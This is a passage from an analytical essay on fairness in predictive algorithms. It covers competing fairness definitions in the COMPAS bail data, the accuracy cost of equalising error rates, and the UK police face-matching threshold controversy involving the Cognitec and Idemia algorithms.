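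This shows at most that Hedden has not ruled out equalised odds for predictions about people. Viganò and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't argue that equalised odds is required. Their distinction doesn't answer a second version of Hedden's case, in which a calibrated system predicts something ordinary, such as reoffending, from ordinary facts about people, and only the assignment to rooms is random. Error rates can still differ between rooms, but it is hard to see how anyone has been treated unfairly because of their room. The case can't settle whether groups with a history of mistreatment have a claim to equal error rates, because the rooms have no such history.

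Hedden treats unfair effects as faults in decisions or in society, not necessarily in the prediction, but *On the Site of Predictive Justice* argues that moral norms also apply to predictive models themselves. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that fairness requires calibration, the criterion Hedden keeps, because people do not regard a lack of it in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias. Some philosophers would replace calibration with a weaker condition called base rate tracking, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences in their base rates. However, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this condition also conflicts with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

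### Equal protection for the innocent

The case for error-rate balance starts with people who did nothing wrong. An innocent black defendant in Broward County was about twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as an innocent white defendant, and can fairly complain about that. The flags were equally reliable for both groups, but this does little to answer the complaint, because reliability is measured across everyone the system flagged, including the guilty.

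Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal treatment should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of traits such as race. If actual conduct is what justifies detention, all innocent defendants are equal in the relevant respect, and error-rate balance follows. If the justification is the risk that a court can see in advance, people with the same risk are equal, and the principle favours calibration. A court can sort defendants only by what it knows about them, because it cannot know what they will do.

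Hellman, a law professor, argues that calibration is the wrong measure of fairness. Calibration requires a score to mean the same for every group, which she says matters for what officials believe about a person, whereas fairness mostly concerns what they do. She proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups. For COMPAS, this ratio was about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

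She reasons that the balance between the two errors normally reflects how a society weighs them. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free in order to convict fewer innocent ones. If juries could convict black defendants on a balance of probabilities but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, everyone would recognise the discrimination. Unequal error ratios between groups look like the same kind of double standard.

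Because of infra-marginality, error ratios can differ between groups even when a system treats them the same way. In the two-group example, the ratio is 2.25 in group A and 0.16 in group B, although the system applies the same threshold to both. Hellman accepts this point. She treats an unequal ratio as a warning sign and not as unfairness in itself, which brings her closer to Hedden than their opposing conclusions suggest.

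Hellman argues that decision makers should respond to the warning in two ways when the group has suffered discrimination. First, they should check the data more carefully, since arrests partly reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest. Second, they should hesitate to use the data even if they are accurate. She gives the example of a parole board that knows that prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. Using this fact may improve the board's predictions, but it also makes people suffer again for a wrong that someone did to them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

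Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, would judge a tool by its total effect on a minority, including the crimes it prevents. Hellman answers with an imaginary exam in which an A grade is about equally reliable for both sexes, but 58% of well-prepared men get a C, compared with 9% of well-prepared women. Unprepared men who never sat the exam might benefit, because they would face less competition for jobs. She argues convincingly that this benefit would not make the exam fair to the men who sat it.

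The comparison with bail is imperfect, though, because the unprepared men benefit from the exam's mistakes, while potential victims of crime benefit from correct flags. A court that equalised false positive rates would lose some of those correct flags. The potential victims' safety may not cancel the unfairness to innocent defendants, but it is a separate reason against equalising the rates.

### Base rates that record injustice

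A system that predicted perfectly would violate statistical parity whenever base rates differed, so parity looks like the crudest definition. Its defenders question whether the recorded base rates are right. Suppose that 60% of people in both groups offended, but the police caught five in six of the offenders in group A and only half of those in group B. The records would show base rates of 50% and 30%, the same as in the two-group example. An accurate model of arrests would then flag more people in A only because the police had caught more of them, while flagging both groups equally would better reflect their equal rates of offending.

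The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues more broadly in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that past inequality in crime and arrests will produce unequal predictions, however an organisation makes them. According to Hellman, Mayson recommends predicting only arrests for serious violent crime, which are more likely to reflect what people did. Corbett-Davies and Goel give similar advice. The Broward gap of 21% to 12% is in arrests for violent crime, so faulty records of minor crime can't explain it, though the figures may still not match actual violence.

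An accurate record can also be troubling. Ben Eidelson, in an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), points out that if merit is unjustly distributed, a system that rewards merit becomes more concerning as its accuracy improves. Better data would fix faulty records but make this problem worse.

Equal flagging does not repair the injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that parity in Broward County would need thresholds of 16% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants, again after correcting the order. If the risk estimates are right, the court would be releasing people who are more dangerous than some of those it detains. Hedden thinks the remedy often belongs outside the decision system. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city might do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners than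 to abandon it. This is a good reply if someone does provide the other remedy, but an employer or a lender usually controls only its own decisions and may reasonably doubt that anyone else will act.

Parity is easier to defend when a decision gives people opportunities. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of the dispute, describes a proposal by Davis and colleagues for hiring software in the technology industry. The software would deliberately give higher scores to women and to trans and non-binary applicants, partly to redress past exclusion and partly because their presence would make the workplace more just. The proposal goes beyond parity but has the same rationale. The employer has changed what it is trying to achieve, so predicting past hiring decisions less accurately is not a drawback.

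### Choosing by the decision

The examples above favor different definitions of fairness partly because the decisions differ. Pretrial detention is punitive in effect, and a false positive means someone is jailed for a crime that would never have happened. Comparing false positive rates across groups is therefore the natural way to check for unfairness.

When a flag brings help, the more serious mistake is to miss someone. If the two-group example described a hospital that offers extra care to patients at high risk, it would miss 16% of the patients in group A who needed care and 53% of those in group B. Group B would have reason to complain, even though group A was the one with reason to complain when the same numbers described detention. Mayson wants to apply this to criminal justice by treating a high score as a reason to offer support. Unequal errors would remain but would do less harm.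 Hellman agrees but expects practical and political obstacles.

Scarcity matters too. A court can release every defendant below its threshold, because releasing one does not require detaining another. A lender with too little capital for all its qualified applicants must turn some away, and a threshold based on costs and benefits does not determine which. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that policymakers might then give priority to particular groups.

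It also matters who is harmed by an error. A needless airport search takes some of the passenger's time and privacy, while a missed terrorist may kill strangers. When a loan defaults, much of the harm falls on the borrower, through fees and damaged credit. A more generous threshold for one group would bring that group more loans but also more defaults, so it might not help them.

Some critics conclude that certain decisions should not rest on predictions. Bernard Harcourt, whose view the same survey describes, argues that punishment should depend on what people have done, not on what they are likely to do. This avoids the conflict between definitions and is persuasive for sentencing. It is less useful for bail, where the court has to predict what will happen before the trial.

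Choosing a fairness definition by context lets an organisation pick whichever measure its system already passes. The choice is more credible if the organisation makes it, and gives its reasons, before seeing the results.

### What people prefer

Several research teams have asked people which definition they prefer. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked instead whether people still want equality when they know the groups differ. They showed 85 participants a series of imaginary systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems for fairness from 1 to 7. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third kept the original 88% and 78%.

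When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred systems that treated the races alike. When there was a ten-point gap between them, the system that kept the gap had the highest average rating. Its lead was statistically significant over the system that gave both races the average, but less certain over the one that gave both the higher figure. The preference for keeping the gap was clearest when the race with the better results had less training data, which suggested that its cases were easier to predict. When that race had more data, the differences between the ratings were not significant.

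Oddly, participants rated 88% for one race and 78% for the other at least as fair as 88% for everyone, which would help one race without harming the other. They may have doubted that the better system was possible. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original figures as a reference point. If so, the ratings partly reflect how the question presented the numbers.

The study provides little evidence about the public or the people such systems affect. Tong and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups on data science, and 52 of the 85 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint. Another 295 people started the survey but did not finish it or failed the quality checks. The questions were also about overall accuracy, so the answers can't show whether people would give up calibration or error-rate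 balance.

Viganò and colleagues cite interviews by Reuben Binns and his team that bear more directly on the argument about coins. Some participants accepted predictions based on a person's own past behaviour but objected to predictions based on other people's behaviour. Almost every system in this field bases its predictions on other people's behaviour.

### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes by showing how much of the gap in arrests comes from policing, how much violence occurs between people of the same racial group, and whether a lender ignored facts that would have identified its safer applicants.

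Other disputes would remain even with perfect evidence. Suppose a complete record of violent crime proved that the Broward figures of 21% and 12% were exactly right. Mayson's worry about distorted arrests would no longer apply to this outcome, but Eidelson's would be just as strong. Corbett-Davies and Goel would still favour one threshold, and Hellman would still hesitate if past injustice had caused the gap. They would disagree about whether a court may judge people by risks that injustice helped to create. Two other questions also depend on values. One is whether an innocent defendant's claim rests on conduct or on the evidence available to the court. The other is whether safety for some members of a group can make up for the wrongful detention of others.

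Many people's answers will depend on how much must be given up. Someone might accept a few additional crimes to equalize false positive rates but refuse many, and how many there would be is a question of fact.

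## How much accuracy does it cost to equalise outcomes between groups?

The loss from a fairness constraint is the difference in performance between the best rule available without it and the best rule that satisfies it. The baseline is therefore the most efficient rule, regardless of how it affects different groups.

### One threshold for everyone

A system's expected efficiency is the sum of p − c over everyone it flags, where p is a person's risk and c is the cost of one flag. This sum is highest when the system flags everyone whose risk exceeds c and no one else. Group membership matters only if it helps to estimate p, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that the most efficient rule applies the same threshold to everyone.

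A fairness constraint links these separate decisions. Under statistical parity, the system must flag the same share of each group, and the best choice is to flag the riskiest people in each. If that share is 40% in the two-group example, the threshold falls among people with a 70% risk in group A and among people with a 20% risk in group B.

Requiring equal false positive rates leads to the same kind of rule. The requirement in effect limits the number of wrongful flags in each group. Flagging someone with a 20% risk adds 0.8 wrongful flags on average, and flagging someone with a 70% risk adds 0.3. Suppose a system flagged three people at 20% and passed over eight people at 70% in the same group. Flagging the eight instead of the three would leave the expected false positive rate unchanged, since either set adds 2.4 wrongful flags, but it would raise the expected number of correct flags from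 0.6 to 5.6. Such swaps remain possible until the system flags people in strict order of risk within each group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best rule under either constraint sets a separate threshold for each group. These thresholds could coincide by chance, but when they differ, at least one is not c. The system then flags some people whose risk is too low to justify flagging them, or fails to flag some whose risk is high enough, which reduces efficiency.

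### The cost in the two-group example

When c is 0.5, the most efficient system flags all 800 high scorers and classifies 76% of the 2,000 people correctly. The false positive rate is 36% in group A and 8.6% (60 out of 700) in group B.

To raise B's rate to 36%, the system would have to wrongly flag 192 more people in B. It already flags every high scorer in that group, so the additional flags would have to fall on low scorers. Four in five of those flags would be wrong, so the system would have to flag 240 more people to reach 192 wrong flags. The records don't distinguish between B's 800 low scorers, so it would have to pick the 240 at random. It would find 48 more true cases, but overall accuracy would fall to 68.8%.

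The system could instead lower A's rate to 8.6% by ignoring some high scores in A. This would spare 137 people a wrongful flag but miss 320 more true cases, and accuracy would fall to 66.9%. Flagging more of B therefore reduces accuracy less. The table compares these rules with two others.

| Rule | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged, A | Wrongly flagged, B | Missed cases, A | Missed cases, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
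| One threshold | 76.0% | 180 | 60 | 80 | 160 |
| Equal false positive rates, flagging more of B | 68.8% | 180 | 252 | 80 | 112 |
| Equal false positive rates, flagging fewer of A | 66.9% | 43 | 60 | 400 | 160 |
| Statistical parity at the lowest cost | 68.0% | 60 | 60 | 360 | 160 |
| False positive rate of at most 20% in each group | 70.7% | 100 | 60 | 267 | 160 |

Statistical parity and equal false positive rates each lower accuracy by seven or eight points. The version of statistical parity that loses the least accuracy stops flagging 400 high scorers in A and changes nothing for B. If a flag means detention, a court that adopts statistical parity could wrongly detain 120 fewer people in A, whereas one that adopts equal false positive rates could wrongly detain 192 more in B.

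### Levelling down

Equalising the false positive rates with the smallest loss of accuracy harms group B without helping group A, where the system still wrongly flags the same 180 people. Philosophers call this levelling down. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that it normally results from how developers pursue fairness. Most definitions of fairness require two rates to match but don't specify the level. Developers usually choose the level that preserves the most accuracy, and changing the decisions where the model is least confident loses the least accuracy. Every group has some of these doubtful cases, so the system changes them in favour of the worse-off group and against the better-off one.

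Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can lower the threshold for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient.

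Mittelstadt and colleagues also ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on public data about income and credit. Both toolkits narrowed the gap between groups partly by making results worse for the better-off group. The runs could not show whether this was avoidable. Developers usually report only the size of the gap, so readers could not tell that any group's results had worsened. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found a worse pattern in image recognition, where most fairness methods lowered the average share of true cases found in every group.

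The objection to levelling down is that it harms some people and helps nobody, which is an improvement only if equality is good in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare levelling down to Jackson, Mississippi, closing all its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them. They allow some exceptions, such as when a benefit is scarce and one group can have it only if another gives something up. Levelling down can also be a temporary protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage. Neither exception applies to cancer screening.

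In the two-group example, the additional flags in B also find 48 true cases, which could be violent crimes. But a court could not give those cases as its reason for equalising the rates, because if it thought 48 more true cases were worth 192 wrongful detentions, it would already have chosen a lower threshold for both groups.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard for every group instead of equality between groups. Harming the better-off group never helps to meet such a standard, but someone still has to decide what the minimum should be. The last row of the table shows the effect of capping the false positive rate at 20%. This prevents 80 wrongful flags in A and changes nothing for B, but it misses 187 more true cases. In tests on income data, Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise found that reaching full parity without harming the better-off group reduced accuracy more than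 the standard method did, while a partial improvement reduced it less.

### Estimates from Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the losses from imposing fairness requirements on bail decisions, using ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida. Their sample was 3,377 black and white defendants, and the outcome was an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They doubted that COMPAS gave the best available estimates of risk, so they trained their own model on all the available facts except race. It was slightly better than COMPAS at ranking defendants by risk.

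Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. Because this share was fixed, a less efficient rule detained lower-risk defendants in place of higher-risk ones. They chose the thresholds using 70% of the data, measured the results on the other 30%, and averaged over 100 random splits.

The single threshold detained 39% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no new arrest for violence, it detained 31% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The next table shows the estimated downsides of removing such gaps, compared with the single threshold. A low-risk detainee is someone the single threshold would have released.

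| Constraint | Share of detainees who were low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

In a population the size of the whole sample, equalising false positive rates would mean detaining about 140 low-risk people, out of roughly 1,000 detainees, and releasing about 140 riskier people instead. The constraint based on prior convictions reduces accuracy less, partly because it is less strict. Under it, a person's record is a legitimate reason for detention, and black defendants in the county were more likely to have prior arrests. If the researchers had treated every fact about a defendant as a legitimate reason, this constraint would not have reduced accuracy at all.

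The increases in crime are proportional, so if 10% of released defendants committed a violent crime under the single threshold, a 7% increase would raise the rate to 10.7%. People would disagree about whether closing a gap between 31% and 14% justifies that increase.

These rules are also not pure levelling down, because the number of detainees was fixed, so detaining one more white defendant meant releasing one more black defendant. A real court has no such quota and could release more black defendants without detaining more white ones, though it would prevent less crime.

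The estimates are rough because they come from one county and the published table gives no margins of error. The sample also included anyone arrested for violence within two years, but left out people with no such arrest unless they had spent two full years outside a correctional facility. This uneven rule, similar to one Barenstein found in ProPublica's analysis, probably makes violent crime look more common than it was. Its effect on the estimated trade-off with fairness is unclear.

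### The Pareto frontier

The Broward estimates compare complete equality with no constraint, but an organisation might want something in between. If we plot every possible rule by its efficiency and the gap it leaves between groups, the best rules lie along one edge, called the Pareto frontier. A rule on this edge cannot become fairer without losing efficiency, or more efficient without losing fairness.

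In the two-group example, the frontier between accuracy and the gap in false positive rates is a straight line from 76% accuracy with a 27-point gap to 68.8% accuracy with no gap. Each one-point reduction in the gap therefore lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a point. The line is straight because every low scorer has the same risk. When risks vary smoothly, the first reductions in the gap lower accuracy only slightly, because the system can start by flagging people just below the threshold, who were almost worth flagging already. Each further reduction involves people further from the threshold and lowers accuracy more.

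There is good reason to accept a small gap between groups, because closing the last few points usually reduces accuracy the most, and even a small tolerance can avoid much of the loss. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes minimising a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other.

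Earlier proofs about the best rules covered complete equality under particular definitions of fairness. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, describe the whole frontier for a wide range of definitions, including some that give priority to the worst-off group. They consider every possible way of turning known facts into a yes-or-no decision, including rules that use group membership, and prove that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to risk within each group. Their proof resembles the swap described earlier: they change the decisions of a rule that does not use thresholds at two levels of risk, which raises efficiency and keeps the fairness measure the same.

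The position of the frontier therefore depends on the spread of risk in each group, how serious each type of error is and the chosen definition of fairness, not on the software. Developers can adjust the training data, build fairness into the training or change the thresholds afterwards, but the same limit applies to all three methods. An auditor can find that limit by testing many pairs of thresholds and keeping those that no other pair beats. This requires only an estimate of how risk is distributed in each group, which is easier to obtain than a good prediction for each person.

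Wilms and Heitz tested this on US census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their thresholds did clearly better than an existing method that trains models to balance accuracy against equal selection rates without using group membership. But when the existing method narrowed the gap in selection rates to five points, it behaved much as if it had a separate threshold for each group. Other facts about a person can reveal their group, so removing group membership from a model's inputs may hide different treatment without preventing it. Wilms and Heitz acknowledge that this is a single example. Their theorem also covers only one fairness measure at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds, which requires two error rates to match across groups.

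A rule can be on the frontier and still be unacceptable. *Algorithm Design* (2021) analyses a frontier defined by each group's error and the gap between them. If one group has the higher error even under the model that suits it best, the frontier can include models that have higher error for both groups than another available model. These models are on the frontier only because the gap is smaller, which is levelling down again.

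### Rules that reject the best candidates

On the frontier, a system sometimes selects people below the threshold and rejects people above it. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) found this for predictive parity.

In one example, a bank gains 7 units when a borrower repays and loses 3 when a borrower defaults, so it profits on average from lending to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. The average chance of repaying is 39% in a large group and 60% in a group a tenth of its size. With the 30% threshold, borrowers would repay 51% of loans in the large group and 63% in the small one.

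The most profitable way to achieve predictive parity brings the repayment rate among borrowers to 56% in both groups. In the large group, the bank raises its threshold to 37%. In the small group, even lending to everyone would give a repayment rate of 60%, which is too high, so the bank has to refuse its best applicants, those with more than an 84% chance of repaying, and lend to everyone else.

A bank would be unlikely to adopt such a policy knowingly, but software that maximises profit under this constraint would produce it. Predictive parity can also hurt the group it is meant to help when the thresholds work normally. If the two groups were the same size, the bank would require a 44% chance of repayment from the group with the lower average and only 8% from the other. Baumann and colleagues found a similar effect in ProPublica's data when they set a heavy penalty for releasing someone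 who reoffends. Without a constraint, the threshold for detention was 15% for everyone. Under predictive parity, it rose to 27% for white defendants and fell to 5% for other defendants.

Other fairness definitions can have the same effect. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that saves sick patients but harms healthy ones. When the average benefit had to be nearly equal in two groups, the most efficient rule withheld treatment from the patients in one group who were most likely to be sick. *Cherry on the Cake* (2024) proves that many fairness constraints can force a system that maximises performance to cherry-pick in this way. A report of equal rates is therefore incomplete unless it also shows whom the system selected within each group.

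### Limited data

Developers never know the frontier exactly, because they have data on only a sample of people. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how this affects models that two groups must share, as US lending law is commonly understood to require. They prove a limit on how far a model estimated from a sample falls short of the best possible one. This limit shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

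Estimation may also increase one group's errors while reducing the other's, so the balance between the groups can differ from the one the developer intended.

More data would help, but the best way to collect it depends on what the developer already knows. If a lender knows the characteristics of all its applicants but has repayment records for only some of them, it should collect more records from the group that has more weight in its objective, or whose outcomes are harder to predict. If it doesn't know those characteristics, and they predict repayment very differently in the two groups, it should collect similar numbers of records from each. Fallah and colleagues derive these results for linear regression and find similar distortions in logistic regression, a common method for producing risk scores.

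### Labels, risk estimates and costs

Estimates of the accuracy lost by equalising outcomes also assume that the labels are correct. Suppose the police recorded only half of the offences by low scorers in group B, so that their true risk was 40% instead of the recorded 20%. Of the 240 additional flags in B, 96 would then be right and 144 wrong. The number of correct decisions would fall by 48, rather than the 144 calculated from the records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that arrest records may similarly understate the risk of white defendants, in which case the estimated loss from detaining more of them would be too high.

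A single threshold for everyone is the most efficient rule only when the scores estimate risk as accurately as the available information allows. If developers have overlooked useful information, a model that uses it might be both fairer and more accurate. Some studies have found that outcomes can be equalised between groups with little or no loss of accuracy.

Finally, the result depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wrongful flag, which people dispute. If they are equally bad, equalising the false positive rates in the two-group example reduces the system's net benefit from 160 to 88, a loss of 45%. If a missed case is 2.6 times as bad, the lowest estimate that Chouldechova cites for reoffending, the loss is about 6%. If it is 15 times as bad, the most efficient system flags everyone, so both groups already have a false positive rate of 100% and there is no loss.

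If c instead rises slightly, to above about 0.53, a wrongful flag counts as at least 12% worse than a missed case. The least harmful way to equalise the rates is then to flag fewer people in A rather than more people in B.

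## What happened when British police tried to reduce bias in face matching?

In 2024, British police chiefs accepted a large loss of efficiency to make a face-matching system fairer, and reversed the decision a month later. Unlike a defendant's future crimes, the identity of the person in a photograph is already a fact, so better software could in principle remove almost all face-matching errors.

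### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and forces run about 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as a security camera, phone or doorbell. The software scores how closely each photograph in the database resembles the probe and returns a candidate list of the best matches. If the police set a threshold, only photographs that score above it appear, so the list may be empty. A trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe by eye, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms.

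The correct match rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return anyone when the person is not in the database. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

A false match can make someone in the database a suspect. It does not directly affect the person in the probe image, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out. But wrong candidates usually have the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the probe image, so a high false positive rate in searches for Black women mostly endangers other Black women.

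### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The database uses an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the algorithm. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and police cadets, and a test database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. The volunteer being searched for was in the test database in 3,513 searches and absent in 3,914.

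With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. But without one, every search for someone who isn't in the database also returns a list of innocent people. The table shows the effect of adding a threshold.

| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
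|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so among Black people the problem almost entirely affected women. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software missed 8% of the people it should have found. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers. The best compromise on these images was probably 0.85, which lowered the correct match rate by 1.6 percentage points compared with 0.80 and removed about nine in ten false positives. The remaining differences in false positives at 0.85 were not statistically significant, though this is weak evidence that the groups' rates were equal.

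The most widely quoted result is that, at a threshold of 0.80, false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women (9.9%) as for white women (0.1%). This ratio is imprecise because the figure for white women probably comes from one volunteer. It is also a poor guide to harm, because at a threshold of 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but the result is far worse for Black women, whose false positive rate rises to 72% (15% for white women).

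If half of all searches were for someone in the database, a match at a threshold of 0.80 would be correct almost every time for White people and about 91% of the time for Black women. The Cognitec algorithm therefore fails both predictive parity and error-rate balance. Both failures disadvantage the same people, and no theorem makes that unavoidable. In the COMPAS dispute, by contrast, flags were about equally reliable for both races.

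The usual defence of a single threshold doesn't apply here either, because it depends on a score meaning the same thing for every group. Thresholds of 0.75 for White people and 0.80 for Black people would give almost identical correct match rates (99.1% and 99.2%) but false positive rates of 2.4% and 5.5%. Compared with using 0.80 for everyone, this would be levelling down, narrowing the gap in false positive rates only by adding false matches for White people. Officers would also have to guess the race of each unknown person before searching.

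Who appears on the candidate lists also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, white men would make up 29% of the wrong top candidates and Black women 9% if searches followed national arrest figures. Those shares would be 4% and 37% if the police searched equally for every group. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of the totals, but Black women are about 1% of people arrested, so their share of the wrong candidates would still be about nine times their share of the searches.

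### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published them. Wilding and Boffey, who saw documents from the chiefs' national council, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council ordered forces to use a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed the change the following month. The council acknowledged in the same documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex.

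At 25,000 searches a month, the fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. That figure counts wrong leads as well as right ones, so it doesn't measure the loss of correct matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only seven percentage points.

The much larger fall in practice has two likely explanations. The first is that many of the lost leads were false. The police database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test, so it contains many more people who happen to resemble the probe. In its later work on live cameras, the laboratory assumes that false positives rise in proportion to the size of the database as long as they are rare. If that also holds here, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20%. The second is that images from real crimes may be worse than the test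 images, so that correct matches score lower and a high threshold removes more of them. The higher threshold would harm investigations more under the second explanation than under the first. The published figures don't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person, so it is unclear which explanation matters more.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police forces now use. But the Home Office states that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false positives were most unequal. The Home Office says the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances", which is too reassuring if those circumstances include normal use.

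Its main defence is that people check every match. This is a real safeguard, and officers must also look for other evidence. However, people are not very good at judging whether two photographs show the same person. Policing Insight cites two standard tests of this skill, with error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%. Officers also have to judge candidates that the software selected for looking like the suspect, which are presumably the hardest cases. The laboratory didn't test human review.

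By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches to the police chiefs' council, but nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. In early 2026, journalists reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Wilding and Booth write in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that retrospective face-matching software had confused him with another person of south Asian heritage, but they do not specify which database the police had searched.

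The delay in publishing the results also weakened outside scrutiny. In December 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, said it was disappointed to have learned of the bias only recently (Figueiredo, 2025, *UK reconsiders facial-recognition regulatory regime after evidence of bias*).

### A more accurate algorithm

The Home Office has chosen a replacement from the company Idemia for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and a database of almost the same size. Idemia's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's. Every correct match scored at least 3,981, and no wrong match scored above 3,051. Any threshold between these numbers therefore found everyone who was in the database and returned no matches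 for people who were not. Error-rate balance and predictive parity both held because the predictions were perfect, which is an exception to the impossibility theorems.

Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.5% for White people, but only the differences by age were statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found 97% of Asian, 95% of White and 93% of Black volunteers, and the rate for Asian volunteers was significantly higher than for the other two groups. It also found a smaller share of women than men.

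But Idemia's advantage does not depend entirely on the perfect range. At a threshold where 2% of searches for people not in the database returned a match, its false positive rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.5% for White people, and it still found everyone who was in the database. Cognitec, at a similar overall rate of 2.7%, had rates of 9.9% and 0.04% for the same groups and missed 1% of the people in the database. Better software made the trade-off between fairness and useful leads much less severe, and on these images it removed the trade-off.

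The trade-off may return when police use images from real crimes. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and photographers retook pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores vary with image quality and that police may need to adjust the threshold. If poor images made some correct matches score lower than some wrong ones, no threshold would separate the two, and the police would again have to decide which errors to accept.

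The real database, with 19 million photographs, is also much larger than the test database. If false positives rise in proportion to size, the rate in the test database must be below about 1 in 10,000 to keep the real rate below 1%. The laboratory ran fewer than 4,000 searches for people who were not in the database, too few to measure such a low rate reliably. The real database probably also has a very different mix of people. If its photographs follow the arrest figures, it holds about six times as many Black women as the test database and more than 400 times as many white men. This could raise false positives most for white men, so the gaps between groups in practice may be very different from those in either test.

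The Idemia algorithm is not yet in use for national searches. In December 2025, the Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced that a new algorithm for retrospective searches would be available for forces to roll out "from next year" and described it as "without bias". The department had earlier said that the algorithm could be used at settings with no significant variation between groups, which was much closer to what the laboratory found.

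Progress in the wider field of face matching has not removed these demographic differences either. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that they persist in the latest tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which compare how well algorithms judge whether two images show the same person.

### Live cameras in Essex

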